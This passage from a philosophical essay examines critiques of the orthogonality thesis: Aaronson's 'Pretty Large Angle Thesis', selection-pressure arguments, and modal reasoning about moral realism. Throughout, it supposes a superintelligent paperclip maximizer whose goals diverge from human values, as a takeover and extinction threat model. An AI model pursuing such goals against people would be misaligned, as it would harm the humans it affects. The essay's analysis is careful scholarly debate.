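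Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, accepts the modest claim and rejects the ambitious one. He says of a paperclip maximizer that has mastered human moral philosophy but never uses it to question its goal: "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial." He compares it to people with IQs of 180 who know philosophy, literature and science as well as anyone but now care mostly about heroin. Such people exist, he says, but normally something had to force their intelligence and their goals apart. He therefore rejects only the "practically-relevant version" of orthogonality, and jokes that he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

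Aaronson estimated about a 2 percent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. In his letter, Yudkowsky treats the destruction of everything we value as the default outcome. Both accept that there could be a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, so the gap between their estimates must come from something else.

Aaronson also argues that anyone who accepts the practical version of orthogonality can't regard education as a means of moral improvement. This counts against the outer bailey, which says there is almost no relationship between what agents know and what they want, but not against the thesis on any of its three readings. Education might morally improve nearly every human because of how humans are built, even if some other possible mind could learn all the same things and still want paperclips.

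### When critics make the same mistake

Critics make the same mistake when they treat a machine that is hard to build as if the idea of it made no sense. Nobody may know how to train a machine that wants only paperclips, but the idea is not contradictory, just as the idea of an airliner was not contradictory in 1850, when nobody knew how to build one. One commenter on Yudkowsky's letter denies the orthogonality thesis because real AIs will not have utility functions, but specifies that this means machines that humans make and raise, "not AI in principle". That qualification makes the comment a reasonable objection to the argument for danger. If the commenter had applied it to all possible AI, it would have treated a prediction about our methods as a limit on what can exist.

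*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* treats instability as a refutation. The essay compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A skillful person may keep the pencil up for a while, but a puff of wind will eventually knock it over. Likewise, the essay argues, an AI that puts effort into making paperclips will eventually lose to AIs that devote all their effort to continuing to exist. Even if that is right, a pencil that stays up for a minute is balanced for that minute, and the thesis requires only that an agent have the intelligence and the goal at the same time. The agent might also have no competitors, and if it has some, it could put off making paperclips until it has beaten them.

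*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) uses a similar idea more carefully. It separates logical possibility from empirical reality and claims only that, among agents that compete and improve themselves, goals that favor intelligence and keeping one's options open have a systematic advantage. If the process has an ultimate attractor, the essay predicts that it will be "neither human morality nor paperclips" but the improvement of intelligence itself, which gives little support to the hope that intelligence will make machines kind. The essay's claim is about which agents will become common, so it can be true even if a paperclip maximizer is possible on all three readings.

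Some critics infer too much from the fact that moral realism may be true. If it is true, and if every superintelligence would grasp the moral truths and have to act on them, then a paperclip maximizer is impossible. But "may" here expresses epistemic possibility, so it follows only that, for all we know, a paperclip maximizer is impossible. The S5 principle that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary doesn't justify the stronger conclusion, because it applies only when "possibly" is metaphysical. In 1800, for all anyone knew, Euler's conjecture could have been necessarily true or necessarily false. If the principle applied to epistemic possibility, it would prove the conjecture both true and false.

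The possible truth of moral realism does have a legitimate use. Suppose someone gives realism a probability of 60 percent, gives 50 percent to the claim that every superintelligence would grasp the moral truths if there are any, and gives 50 percent to the claim that grasping them would then always determine what it does. The probability that all three are true is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

This person should assign at least a 15 percent probability to the view that no superintelligence could want only paperclips. That is a reason to worry somewhat less, but it is far from proof that there is nothing to worry about.

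Critics can also mistake a missing proof of possibility for a proof of impossibility. Picturing a paperclip maximizer doesn't establish that our physics allows one, and neither does AIXI or Armstrong's super-agent. These objections refute some arguments that a paperclip maximizer is possible, but they don't show that our physics rules one out. Geraschenko suspects that there are theorems restricting the goals of powerful minds, but until someone states and proves such a theorem, nobody knows which goals it excludes, and kindness might be one of them. Nobody has proved that our laws of nature allow a superintelligence that cares about people, either, so a critic who treats every unproved possibility as an impossibility would have to rule that out too.
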